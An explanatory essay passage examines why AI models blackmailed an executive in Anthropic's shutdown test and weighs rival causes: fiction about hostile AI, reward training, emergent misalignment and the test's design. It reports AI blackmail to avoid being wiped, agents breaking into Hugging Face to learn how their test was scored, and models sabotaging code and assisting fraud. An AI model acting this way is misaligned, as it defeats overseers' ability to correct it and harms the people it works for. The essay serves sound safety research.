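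Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on situations resembling the test, which makes its score less impressive. It didn't train later models on such situations, but they could have learned about the published test from their training text. The company acknowledges that its tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

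Even if stories about good AIs reduce blackmail, that doesn't show that stories about bad AIs caused it. Advice about an electricity grid also reduced blackmail, without any fiction.

### What Claude's constitution says about fictional AI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model that it is a new kind of entity and not "the robotic AI of science fiction", that past and present fears about AI don't necessarily apply to it, and that it may be able to prove those fears wrong. The last point is the closest the passage comes to the acceptance argument. The passage is mainly meant to stop the model from using fictional robots as a guide to its own character.

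In a separate account of the idea that AI assistants are like characters, Anthropic writes that being an AI comes with "concerning baggage", citing HAL and the Terminator. It suggests that developers should create better role models and include them in training text, and it sees its constitution as a step towards this.

Claude's constitution, like those researchers have written for robots, is in ordinary language, but Anthropic also trains the model on it. An earlier version listed separate principles. The new one explains its reasons because Anthropic says a model that understands why it should do something will cope better with unforeseen situations. The experiments on blackmail support this, since examples with reasons worked much better than examples without.

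The document also departs from Asimov's laws, which rank the ban on harm above obedience. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put what it calls broad safety, which mainly means not undermining human oversight, above its wider ethical judgement. Claude may refuse to take part in something abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage or escape to stop the people properly in charge from correcting it or switching it off. VIKI would break this rule by imposing a dictatorship for humanity's own good.

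Anthropic justifies the ranking by the risk that training has given a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model, rather than by concern about the public. No experiment has isolated the effect of the sentence about science fiction, because the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution as a whole.

### Rival explanations

Claude could have learned blackmail from human characters. Novels and newspapers often describe people who threaten to reveal an affair, and models sometimes write as if they were human. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The constitution warns that Claude might act badly if it adopted human anxieties about ceasing to exist. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that it is a human employee whom Kyle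 is about to dismiss. If it threatened him as often as it does when told it is an AI, stories about AI would not be needed to explain the blackmail.

Another explanation is that training rewards models for reaching goals, and blackmail is one way to reach them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored, are a possible example. To test this, researchers could heavily train some copies of a pretrained model with rewards for finishing tasks, then compare how often those copies and the others blackmail.

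Rewards and stories could also work together. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure computer code led it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. They explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 characters a model could play are malicious, and that half of the malicious characters and 5 per cent of the others would slip insecure code into their work. Then 50 malicious characters and 45 others would write such code, so seeing it raises the probability that the character is malicious from 10 per cent to 53 per cent.

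The same researchers report that the effect disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. In the invented figures, perhaps 90 per cent of each group would then write it, so the probability would stay at 10 per cent. On this account, training that accidentally rewards cheating could select a malicious character, and fiction could supply the rest of its personality. Both removing the villains from the training text and fixing the rewards would then help.

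The test itself may also invite blackmail. Its combination of a threatened AI, a strong goal and a secret affair makes blackmail easy to predict, and few real inboxes contain all three. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real, which suggests they were not just playing along with a test. But a model writing a dramatic story might also state that the situation is real, because a character in the story would believe it. Varying the scenario would be more informative, either by hiding the affair among hundreds of dull messages or by giving the model a proper way to object to the wipe.

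Newer failures look less like science fiction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Developers and lawmakers who watch only for a takeover like Skynet's could miss such problems.

To separate the explanations properly, researchers would have to train several otherwise identical models. They could pretrain one on text without fiction about hostile AI, one without factual writing about it, one without stories of human blackmail and one on the unchanged text. They could then train copies of each with and without rewards for reaching goals. At the size Tice and colleagues used, pretraining the four models would take about 80,000 hours of computing. Models able to read Kyle's e-mail and act on it would have to be more capable, and would probably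 take much more computing to train.
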